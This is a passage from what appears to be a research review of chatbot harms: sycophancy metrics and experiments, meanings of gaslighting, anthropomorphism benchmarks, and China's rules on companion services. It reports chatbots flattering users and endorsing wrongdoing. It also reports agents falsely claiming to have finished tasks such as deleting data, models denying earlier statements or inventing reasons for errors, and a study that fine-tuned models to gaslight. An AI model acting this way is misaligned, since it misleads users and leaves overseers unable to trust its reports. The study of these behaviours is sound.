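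Many questions have no agreed answer that a chatbot could abandon. For these, Ye and colleagues describe a proposal by Atwell and others to compare the chatbot with a perfectly rational reader. A user's opinion is a piece of evidence, so some movement towards it is reasonable. Suppose a chatbot is 80% confident in one of two options, and the user, who is right 60% of the time on such questions, prefers the other. The odds for the chatbot's option should fall from 4 to 1 to

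$$4 \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 2.7$$

which is a confidence of about 73%. If the chatbot drops to 40%, about 33 of the 40 points it moved are excess agreement. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to decide how reliable the user is.

### Measuring social sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term social sycophancy for affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In the paper's example, a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the chatbot replies, "You did what's right for you." The reply may be exactly what the user hoped to hear, but a test of agreement with stated claims would find no sycophancy because the chatbot contradicted the user.

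They measured it by the action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that explicitly affirm what the user did or plans to do, out of all replies that take an explicit position. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on three sets of prompts:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did, against a human rate of 39%.
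- On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers judge who was at fault in a dispute, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers had chosen only posts in which readers blamed the writer.
- On 6,560 statements about problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The last figure excludes replies that took no explicit position. For a typical model, only 1,432 replies to the 6,560 statements were explicit enough to include. If about 47% of those were endorsements, the model openly endorsed roughly one in ten of the problematic actions, rather than nearly half. That is still a poor record for a list that includes forgery. The strict count also leaves out replies that help with a bad plan without comment, which can amount to approval.

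The comparison with human responses also has problems. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes a critic, Meng, who objects that highly rated online comments may not represent how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. For example, a friend might well side with a writer whom a Reddit forum condemned. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum has its own norms, but report that their results held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead.

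ELEPHANT, a related benchmark also led by Cheng, is broader. It compares chatbots with people on four behaviours: validating the user's feelings, being indirect, accepting the user's framing of a problem, and endorsing conduct that others consider wrong. A reply can accept the user's framing even if it contains no praise. For example, if a user asks how to make a "lazy" colleague do more work, the chatbot might suggest tactics without asking whether the colleague is lazy.

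ELEPHANT ranked Google's Gemini as the least sycophantic model tested, while SycEval, a benchmark based on factual rebuttals, ranked it as the most sycophantic. Ye and colleagues argue that both can be right because the benchmarks test different behaviours. Companies now train models to resist factual pushback, but the pressure to be agreeable may remain in conversations about feelings and relationships. OpenAI said that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, but ELEPHANT still found substantial sycophancy in its personal advice. A company's claim to have made a chatbot less sycophantic is therefore of little use unless the company says which test it used.

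### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as a person in one of four disputes. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or disapproved of it. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI system.

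In the third experiment, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version to affirm the user about as often as commercial models do and the other to disapprove.

Participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. This table gives the difference between the affirming and the disapproving reply:

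| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Neither the tone nor the stated source significantly changed these effects. People trusted the same reply less when they thought an AI system had written it, but it influenced them just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

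Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher and were about 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. In the imagined disputes with varied tone and in the live chats, they reported 6% to 9% more trust in the system. Many described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The biggest weakness is the lack of a neutral chatbot to compare with the affirming and disapproving ones. Criticism may have made people more apologetic, which would explain some of the gap and mean that flattery does less damage than it appears to. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot as the main comparison in later experiments and added a challenging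 one in two of them, so the effect of agreement can be separated from that of criticism.

In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had already judged the participant's position to be wrong, but nobody had judged the real conflicts that participants discussed in the live chats. Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes situations, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment shows that a flattering chatbot can change how people see a quarrel, but not how often the change is for the worse. It also measured intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone later made up.

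### Measurements from 2026

The 11 models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so these percentages describe an older generation. For newer systems, Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 analysis of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. Pushback may cause some of that difference, but people might also argue more about topics where Claude already tends to agree, such as their relationships. Anthropic also reported that training on artificial examples cut sycophancy about relationships by roughly half in two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

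The 9% can't be compared directly with the 47% to 51% from the earlier experiments, so it doesn't show that the problem has mostly gone away. Anthropic counted ordinary requests for guidance, while Cheng and colleagues used many prompts in which the user had done something wrong and left out replies that took no position. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and Ye and colleagues call for independent evaluation of whether sycophancy has fallen and, if so, which type.

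### When warmth is what the user needs

Validation can be the most useful thing a chatbot offers, for example to someone whose father has just died, but several of the measures described here would count at least some of it as sycophancy. Users also distinguish between kinds of agreeableness. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) found three components in how people perceive sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People associated excitement, but not obsequiousness, with positive qualities.

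This is a good objection to treating every kind word as a fault, but a much weaker defence of endorsing what people do. Telling someone "it makes sense that you were angry with your sister" accepts a feeling, while telling them "you were right to throw her out" approves an action without hearing from the sister. OpenAI's October 2025 specification similarly instructs the model to affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress.

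Cheng and colleagues' first experiment supports the distinction. A warm tone had no significant effect on people's belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship, but endorsement changed both. A chatbot can therefore, in principle, be kind while disagreeing.

Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate in training, and researchers have found that training models to be warmer also makes them more sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between getting on with the user and staying truthful. The boundary also moves during a conversation. Comfort that suits the first message about a quarrel may be unhelpful by the tenth, when the user asks whether to cut off contact for good.

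### Definitions in law and policy

In December 2025, a coalition of 42 US Attorneys General wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character Technologies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (US Attorneys General, 2025; Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). A footnote to the letter defines sycophancy as what happens when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval". The footnote says the model may do this by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate it, especially by giving flattering or agreeable replies, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions or reinforcing negative emotions.

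Most of that list repeats OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o update almost word for word, so it fits the best-known case. But "single-mindedly" is an odd standard. Read literally, it might exclude even that update, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on several reward signals and user approval was only one of them. The definition also depends on how the company trained the model, as the incentive test for manipulation does.

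Bills in California and New York define sycophancy by its consequences. According to Ye and colleagues, California's SB 1119 defines a chatbot as "excessively sycophantic" if its behaviour is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". This definition avoids questions about training, but it would also cover much of what people call manipulation. The bill also doesn't specify which replies have that effect.

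The attorneys general made 16 demands, including safety tests before release, independent audits and procedures for recalling a dangerous model. They also asked companies to track and categorise complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics. To categorise complaints consistently, the companies would have to agree whether praising a bad novel belongs in the same category as encouraging a delusion.

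## Gaslighting

In *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Kirk-Giannini traces the word "gaslighting" to *Gas Light*, a 1938 play that was made into a film in 1944. A husband secretly searches the apartment above his own for jewels, and the gas lamps at home dim while he is out. When his wife notices, he tries to convince her that she cannot trust her own perceptions.

The word now also has a looser sense. Philosophy News quotes a dictionary definition that covers "grossly misleading someone especially for one's own advantage", with no mention of self-doubt. The person in North Carolina who accused ChatGPT and its maker of theft was therefore using "gaslighting" in an accepted sense.

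### Does gaslighting need an intention?

The philosopher Kate Abramson treats gaslighting as a wrong that one person does to another. In *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, Spear (2020) called Abramson's 2014 analysis the most thorough to date. On her account, gaslighters try, consciously or not, to make someone feel that their reactions, memories or beliefs are not just mistaken but groundless, typically to the point of seeming crazy. Her book *On Gaslighting* (2024) adds that gaslighters aim to make the target feel incapable of forming appropriate beliefs.

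The words "consciously or not" mean that gaslighters can be unaware of what they are doing, but they must still be trying to do it. A chatbot that wrongly denies having said something gives no sign of such an aim. If someone had instructed it to convince users that they were confused, that person would have the aim and would be using the chatbot to achieve it.

The sociologist Paige Sweet puts more weight on inequalities of gender, sexuality and race, arguing that gaslighting does more harm when abusers can draw on them. A husband who calls his wife irrational, for example, draws on an old stereotype about women. For her 2019 study, summarised in Contexts' *Gaslighting Doesn’t Mean Crazy*, Sweet interviewed 43 women from domestic-violence support groups.

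Sweet later conducted 122 more interviews, which she describes in Scientific American's *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality*. She found that gaslighting is a process rather than a single incident. Gaslighters deny or distort what happened, isolate and shame their targets, and attack their credibility, though not always on purpose. One interviewee, "Audrey", has been in hospital for mental illness, but her mother insists that she is just lazy. Audrey has come to wonder whether her mother is right, though she doesn't think her mother means to gaslight her.

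Sweet's account therefore requires a power imbalance but not intention. Unlike Audrey's mother, an ordinary chatbot doesn't control anybody's housing or income. An employer's chatbot that handles holiday requests comes closer, because the employer can act on its output. McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025) presents a psychological model that puts more emphasis on trust. Willis Klein, who helped to develop the model, says that gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person. Chatbot users are more likely to trust a chatbot than to be subordinate to one.

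Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, offers a definition that doesn't require any intention to undermine the listener. It has four conditions, in slightly simplified form:

1. The speaker intentionally tells the listener something.
2. If it were true, the listener would have good reason to think that she lacks competence in some area. She knows this, and the speaker is in a position to know it.
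3. The speaker doesn't know that it is true, or that the listener lacks that competence.
4. The listener gives significant weight to what the speaker says.

The listener then faces a dilemma, because she must doubt either herself or someone she trusts. In an example Kirk-Giannini takes from Abramson, a graduate student tells her peers that she feels ostracised because of her gender. They ask for examples and explain away each one as a misreading or an overreaction. Kirk-Giannini argues that this is gaslighting even if the peers do it only out of contrarianism.

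The third condition is a problem when the speaker is a chatbot. If chatbots have no beliefs, they never know anything, so they meet this condition even when they are right. Suppose a user misremembers her own message and the chatbot quotes it back correctly. The definition, read literally, could count this as gaslighting. A workable substitute is to ask whether the chatbot had good evidence, such as the message itself.

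| Account | What it requires | Can a chatbot gaslight? |
|---|---|---|
| Abramson | An aim, conscious or not, to make someone feel incapable of sound judgement | Only if the system itself can have such an aim; otherwise the gaslighter is whoever gave the instruction |
| Sweet | A power imbalance and a pattern over time | Possibly, most clearly when it acts for an institution with power over the user |
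| Kirk-Giannini | A challenge to the listener's competence, made without knowledge to someone who trusts the speaker | Yes, if producing a sentence counts as intentionally communicating it |

When coding user reports, it is safer to say that a chatbot had a gaslighting effect than that it gaslit someone. Evidence of the effect is that the person came to doubt their perception, memory or sanity, which they can report themselves. Whether the chatbot gaslit them may depend on an aim that neither the user nor the coder can observe.

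### Six things users call gaslighting

Users apply the word "gaslighting" to several kinds of conduct with different causes. A useful test for telling them apart, from Kirk-Giannini, is whether the chatbot's claim, if true, would be good evidence that the person lacks competence. Telling someone that the yellow vase in front of her is blue passes the test, because people with working eyesight don't make that mistake in good light. A competent palaeontologist can be wrong about why the dinosaurs went extinct, so telling her that her theory is implausible doesn't pass.

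**Insisting on a false fact.** In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a user who wanted cinema times for *Avatar: The Way of Water* that the film wasn't out yet. It insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might be showing the wrong date. A language model has no clock and learns from text that stops at some point, so it can get the date wrong unless the app supplies it and the model uses it correctly. Not knowing the year would be a sign of serious confusion, so Bing's claim passes the test. But the user could easily check the date, so they were more likely to feel irritated than to doubt themselves. Most factual disputes, such as one over a chemical's boiling point, don't pass the test.

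**Denying an earlier statement.** A chatbot can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation exceeds this limit, the app may drop or summarise the oldest messages. If the user then mentions a promise the chatbot made in one of those messages, the chatbot may deny making it.

Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026), in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, include gaslighting in a catalogue of privacy threats for software engineers. In their example, a human-resources chatbot tells an employee that a holiday has been approved and later denies having said so, "effectively 'gaslighting' the employee". The example is hypothetical, although they built the framework partly by analysing the design of an HR chatbot. Their new category, "interference with personal decision making", also includes chatbots that tell people what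 they want to hear, so a count of threats in this category would combine gaslighting with flattery.

People rely on their memory of recent conversations, so a flat denial strongly challenges their competence. An employee who can scroll up and find the approval will probably just be angry, but one who spoke to the chatbot aloud, or whose app doesn't keep old conversations, may begin to doubt their memory. Keeping a log would help, but the same framework treats logs as a privacy threat because they can stop users from plausibly denying that they made sensitive requests.

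A chatbot may invent a reason for an error. Suppose it adds up a column of expenses incorrectly and, when the user asks why, replies that it left out the refunds as she had requested, though she never made that request. When asked for an explanation, a model produces a plausible one, whether or not it matches how the model reached the wrong total. This reply could make the user doubt her memory of what she asked for, whereas "I misread row 12" might be equally untrue but would give her no reason to doubt herself.

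**Claiming success for work not done.** In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had email accounts, files and software tools. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. For example, agents claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A model can write "done" even when an action has failed, unless something in the system checks the result.

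This is a false report about the agent's work, and it doesn't question the user's mind. The Pennsylvania complaint to the FTC, about work that ChatGPT claimed to have saved, describes the same kind of false report. That case would come closer to gaslighting if the chatbot insisted the saved file was there after the user had looked for it and found nothing.

**Denying what the user perceives.** Here the chatbot does roughly what the husband does in the play. In the survey, P141 stopped trusting their senses after a chatbot linked noises at home to past schizophrenia. The chatbot couldn't hear the house, so it had no good evidence either way. Its suggestion most likely came from the psychiatric history P141 had mentioned. Of the six, this case matches the label most clearly, even without any intent. A more accurate reply would have been that a chatbot cannot tell whether a noise is real. Confirming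 a false perception can also do serious harm.

Suppose the company behind a companion app replaces its model overnight without telling users. The next morning, a user notices that her companion has become colder and asks it what happened. The new model has no information about the switch and answers that nothing has changed. The user's perception is correct, but the only party she can ask contradicts it, and she may well conclude that she is imagining things.

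Intention is easier to judge in this case because the company knows about the change and can explain why it kept quiet. The company also controls both the product and the information about it, which fits Sweet's emphasis on power. A dated list of changes in the app would remove much of the doubt.

### Making models gaslight on purpose

In *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether prompts and training could turn a model into a gaslighter. They first asked ChatGPT to use a fictional person's profile to write plans for making him think badly of himself. Some plans used negative stereotypes that he was meant to accept as descriptions of himself. ChatGPT then turned the plans into 2,000 conversations between a manipulative psychologist and a user.

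The team further trained (fine-tuned) three open models on these conversations, which lowered their resistance to prompts that elicit gaslighting by 29.26% on average. However, the altered models were about as harmful as the originals on a standard set of dangerous questions, so a company that ran only that test could miss the change. Training on safe replies instead increased resistance by 12.05% on average and reduced general helpfulness by about 2%.

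The study defines gaslighting very broadly. In one of its examples, a keen traveller says he failed a maths test, and the chatbot suggests that his love of travel may have distracted him. This might be unkind, but it gives him little reason to question his memory or sanity. The instruction to make someone "think badly of himself" describes an attack on self-esteem, which is a different harm from gaslighting.

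The user in these conversations was also simulated, and could be scripted to help the psychologist succeed. The results show that models can learn to write belittling replies, but not that those replies would make a real person doubt themselves. One of the safety methods trained models to offer encouragement and comfort however negative the user's mood was. That could reduce belittling but increase sycophancy.

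A newer test, *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), divides the 13 harmful behaviours from the Replika study by Zhang and colleagues into 135 specific test points. Gaslighting is one of the points under manipulation. A language model played a user who tried to provoke the behaviour, while the model under test played the companion.

Across ten models, the share of conversations with the targeted harm rose from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven. Longer conversations matter especially for gaslighting, because a chatbot cannot deny an earlier statement until it has made one. But the main results give rates only for whole categories, not for gaslighting separately. Each category has 100 scenarios and about ten test points, so a gaslighting rate would be based on roughly ten conversations per model at each length.

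### Missing rates

None of these studies measures how often chatbots gaslight people in ordinary use, and Chandra and colleagues published no count for the label. The closest figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who labelled roughly 1% of Replika excerpts as manipulation, a category that includes gaslighting. This is only a rough upper limit on the share of gaslighting in screenshots from one early app.

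The studies also don't report how often narrower behaviours, such as denying an earlier statement or inventing a reason for an error, occur in ordinary use. These would be easier to measure because they don't depend on what the user felt. For example, a researcher could get a chatbot to make a promise, continue the conversation until the promise no longer fits in the context window, and then ask about it. "I can't see that part of our conversation" would be an acceptable answer, while "I never said that" would count as a false denial. Finding out how often false denials lead to self-doubt would still require asking users.

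### When the model is the target

Some papers use "gaslighting" for the reverse, when a user pressures a model to abandon a correct answer. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) calls this "negation-based gaslighting" and tests it on models that answer questions about videos. After false denials from the user, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 61.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 65.8% to 23.7% for Qwen3-VL. Some versions added emotional pressure, such as "I can't believe you made such a basic mistake!"

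This is the pushback test for sycophancy under another name. In an appendix on the ethics of their experiment, Shapira and colleagues also use the word for people who pressure an agent. A literature search for "gaslighting" will therefore find rates at which models give in to users, which readers could easily mistake for the missing rates at which chatbots make users doubt themselves.

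## Human-like and machine-like presentation

The person in Florida who came to doubt their own perception blamed ChatGPT's human-like responses. Researchers call this human-likeness anthropomorphism, but they use the word for three things: the wording of a chatbot's replies (such as "I missed you"), the design choices behind that wording (such as a company's decision to reward friendly replies in training), and the user's perception of the chatbot as human-like (such as the feeling that it missed them).

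A person can perceive a machine in human terms even when its wording is barely human-like. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, describe people who felt that a self-checkout machine had been rude by publicly shaming them over a scanning mistake, even though they knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant any offence. Conversely, a user can dismiss a chatbot's "I missed you" as a stock phrase.

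Designers have several reasons to make chatbots human-like. People already know how to talk to each other, so a human-like system is easier to use. Companies may also want to increase trust or persuade a customer to complete a purchase. Alberts and colleagues attribute chatbots' use of emojis and exclamation marks, and their calling users "friend", partly to user studies in which such features made people more engaged. A user report can describe how human the chatbot seemed and perhaps quote its wording, but it seldom contains evidence of which of these reasons applied.

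### Nineteen kinds of human-like wording

DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, classified the wording. They gathered 395 exchanges from 50 news articles, social-media posts and research papers in which somebody had described a system as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers annotated each reply, marking anything that a reader might find human-like. The team then grouped the annotations into 19 types and compared them with earlier research. These are some of the types:

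| Type | Example from the collection |
|---|---|
| Emotions | Bing Chat claimed that it could feel happy, sad and angry |
| Embodiment | Meta AI claimed to have a child in a New York City school programme |
| Reciprocation | Google's Bard claimed that it, too, used to burn cheaper incense |
| Relationships | Bing Chat told someone, "You are one of my favorite users" |
| Vulnerability | Bing Chat begged a journalist not to hate or judge it |
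| Right to privacy | Bing Chat complained that a journalist had written about it without its consent |
| Self-assessment | Meta AI described an earlier reply as "an error on my part" |

The taxonomy also has five "lenses", or broad questions about whether a reply's wording suggests an inner life, a social position, a physical existence, the ability to make decisions, or skill in communicating. One sentence can suggest several of these. For example, the claim about the child implies a body, a past and a family.

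An absurd claim by a chatbot may do less harm than a plausible one. When a companion chatbot suggested going for brunch, the user asked how that could work with an AI. Bing Chat's claim that it had watched developers through their webcams was easier to believe, because software can operate a webcam.

Some types are useful as well as human-like. "I'm not quite sure" warns people not to rely on an answer, but it also suggests that the chatbot is a good judge of its own limits. Even "I'm just a language model!" can make a chatbot seem human-like by suggesting self-awareness. This complicates a recommendation from participants in Chandra and colleagues' workshops, who thought it might help to remind distressed users that a chatbot isn't human.

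DeVrio and colleagues don't draw a firm line between human-like and other wording, because people perceive human-likeness differently and all language is human to begin with. They also worry that if emotional language, for example, counts as more human, people who write unemotionally might seem less human.

Because the taxonomy is so open, it is useful for describing chatbot behaviour but poorly suited to coding harm. A coder who looked for all 19 types would find human-likeness in almost every reply, including polite refusals. The team did not test which types most affect perception or cause harm. They also drew heavily on notorious conversations, with 15 of their 50 sources concerning Bing Chat. Narrower categories, such as Akpinar and colleagues' four kinds of human-like claim, are more practical for counting.

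### Measuring human-likeness over several turns

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built an automated test called AnthroBench. It scores 14 behaviours in conversations of five turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 120 opening messages designed to elicit human-like replies, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?"
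2. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, adapted each message to eight situations, including planning a trip and coping with burnout. This produced 960 openings.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user in conversations with four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large.
4. Three other language models judged whether each reply contained each of 13 behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. Software counted the fourteenth, first-person pronouns.

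All four models had similar profiles. Relationship-building was the most common category, and first-person pronouns and validation of the user each appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Human-like behaviour was most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching. The percentages don't describe ordinary use because the researchers chose conversation openings that invited such behaviour.

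For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. A test with one question and one reply would miss those cases. But the result doesn't show that chatbots become more human-like as a conversation continues, because four of the five turns come after the first. Suppose a behaviour has a 10% chance of appearing in every reply, whatever came before. In 1,000 conversations, it would appear in the first reply 100 times and make its first appearance later about 310 times. The share of late first appearances would be

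$$1-\frac{0.1}{1-0.9^5}\approx 0.76$$

although the chatbot's behaviour never changed.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that human-like behaviour in one reply made it more likely in the next, especially claims about having a body or inner states. They suggest that such behaviour establishes a pattern. The topic could also explain some of this, because the simulated user was instructed to stay focused on its opening question, so a conversation that began with the chatbot's childhood would probably still be about that two messages later.

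### Checks against human judgement

The researchers checked the test in two ways. First, they asked 37 people to label a sample of 924 exchanges, with three people judging each one. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two coders:

| Category | Behaviours | Alpha between human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns | 0.27 to 0.62, excluding pronouns |
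| Internal states | Desires, emotions, agency | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Physical embodiment | Having a body, movement, sensory input | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation, relatability, explicit reference to a friendship or romance with the user | 0.10 to 0.27 |

The judge models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. That standard is low for empathy, where human raters agreed on only 55.6% of cases (alpha 0.11). The three lowest agreement values were all in relationship-building, the category that dominated the results. The finding that chatbots seem human-like mostly through empathy and validation therefore depends on some of the least reliable labels. Human raters agreed much more on whether a chatbot had claimed a personal history.

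Second, the researchers tested whether the behaviours affect what people perceive. They randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One had instructions to show the behaviours often and the other to avoid them. The latter could not use "I", express empathy or claim feelings, and could explain that it was just a language model if asked.

Participants then rated the chatbot on four five-point scales, one of which ran from machine-like to human-like. The average was 4.00 for the human-like version and 3.25 for the other. Ibrahim and colleagues report this as a 14.9% difference, apparently a share of the five points, but it is 23% of the lower score. Participants who used the human-like version were also more likely to describe it in terms that suggested a person.

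The experiment supports the test as a whole but can't show which behaviours matter, because the instructions changed them all at once. Removing human-like wording reduces the perception of human-likeness but doesn't eliminate it. Participants rated the restricted version 3.23 on the scale from unconscious to conscious, slightly above the midpoint, even though it had to deny being sentient.

### Why users complain in both directions

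In the survey by Chandra and colleagues, participant P153 felt both uneasy and attached when a chatbot acted like a friend. P60 felt that the chatbot was the only way they were being heard. P126 wrote that the chatbot had given them "a false sense of friendship" and made it easier to withdraw from their own development. P221 came to prefer an AI companion to human relationships because the conversations were idealised.

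Others, including P231 and P54, complained instead of a robotic or generic manner. P196 found one reply borderline offensive and felt that they lacked support, "even support from a fictional AI agent". The reply hurt P196 even though they clearly knew that the chatbot wasn't a person. This fits Alberts and colleagues' argument that people react to a system as a social actor whether or not they believe it has intentions.

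A single chatbot can cause both kinds of harm. Alberts and colleagues expect an insensitive remark to hurt more when it comes from a system that has acted like a friend or therapist. A canned recommendation to see a doctor may therefore be easier to accept from a plain search tool than from a companion chatbot after an hour of affectionate conversation.

The same words can also please one person and patronise another. Alberts and colleagues give the example of an app that congratulates someone on walking zero steps, which can seem sarcastic. In a more realistic hypothetical case, praise for walking 200 steps might encourage someone recovering from surgery but make a marathon runner feel mocked.

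Whether a friendly or impersonal manner is harmful therefore depends on the person and their purpose. Coders need to record what the person wanted from the chatbot as well as how it behaved.

False claims are partly an exception. If a chatbot invents a child at a school and describes that child's experience, it misleads any parent who believes it, lonely or not. The damage still depends on what the parent does next, but a developer can prohibit the claim without knowing the parent's circumstances, which makes false claims easier to address than friendly relationship-building. Ibrahim and colleagues think that companies' training already discourages references to a family or childhood but encourages relationship-building.

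A chatbot can be kind without pretending to be human. For example, it could write "That sounds exhausting" and then explain that it is an AI system and cannot replace a friend.

### Experiments on trust, attachment and loneliness

Whether perceiving a chatbot as human-like is harmful depends on what effects this perception has. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which users thought human-like systems were more accurate or formed unrealistic emotional attachments to them. Results from larger experiments are less consistent.

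*Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest well-known trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The engaging voice, the most human-like of the three versions, did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

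People who used ChatGPT very heavily did report more dependence. But the researchers assigned only the type of voice, and participants largely decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people dependent, or people prone to dependence may have used it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. Voice is also only one form of human-likeness, so the result doesn't rule out harm from a chatbot that claims to love its user.

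The effects of human-like design may also depend on culture. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (Schimmelpfennig, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 3,500 people in ten countries. A more human-like design made people perceive the chatbot as more human-like, but it did not consistently increase engagement or trust. Some design choices that increased reported trust in Brazil reduced it in Japan.

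Participants in those experiments judged human-likeness more by how well the conversation flowed and whether the chatbot understood their perspective than by signs of consciousness. This may help explain why the restricted version of Gemini, which could not claim feelings but could hold a coherent conversation, still scored above the midpoint.

These null results weaken the assumption that a more human-like chatbot always increases trust or attachment. They don't contradict P60 or P153, since a design can have little average effect and still harm a few people badly.

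### China's rules on human-like services

China regulates some of these services directly. Five government departments, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that their stated aims include developing the industry healthily, safeguarding national security and protecting citizens' rights. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that had become more prominent before the rules.

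Article 2 defines the scope. A law firm's full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that a service must meet three main conditions:

- It uses AI to serve the public within China.
- It simulates a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication.
- It provides continuing emotional interaction.

The third condition excludes many chatbots that merely sound human. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules cover AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships, but not customer-service bots without ongoing emotional interaction. The rules therefore take a chatbot's purpose into account, which the survey's conflicting complaints suggest they should. They are harder to apply to a general assistant that some people use for spreadsheets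 and others confide in regularly.

Providers must meet content requirements, carry out safety assessments, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly users. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary in *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 13 requires them to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them, and Article 19 requires them to give users a convenient way to leave. This addresses obstacles to closing an app, but an exit button alone wouldn't stop a companion chatbot from pleading with a user who is about to leave.

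董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, welcome the measures as China's first dedicated rules for such services but consider them too imprecise. They propose a general definition with a list of covered services, separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and risk assessment in advance.

Their most relevant criticism here is that the rules identify vulnerable groups by age alone. They would also consider a person's mental condition, because a 30-year-old with severe anxiety may be more vulnerable than many minors or elderly people. But a provider would have to find out about the anxiety, either by asking or by inferring it from private conversations. To protect such users, companies might therefore have to collect some of the most sensitive information that people share with a chatbot.

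## Refusals and loss of service

A company that wants to protect anxious users without identifying them can train its chatbot to refuse risky subjects for everyone. But refusals can also hurt people. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Single Turn* that they differ from most chatbot failures because companies design refusals to keep users safe.

### Two meanings of "denial of service"

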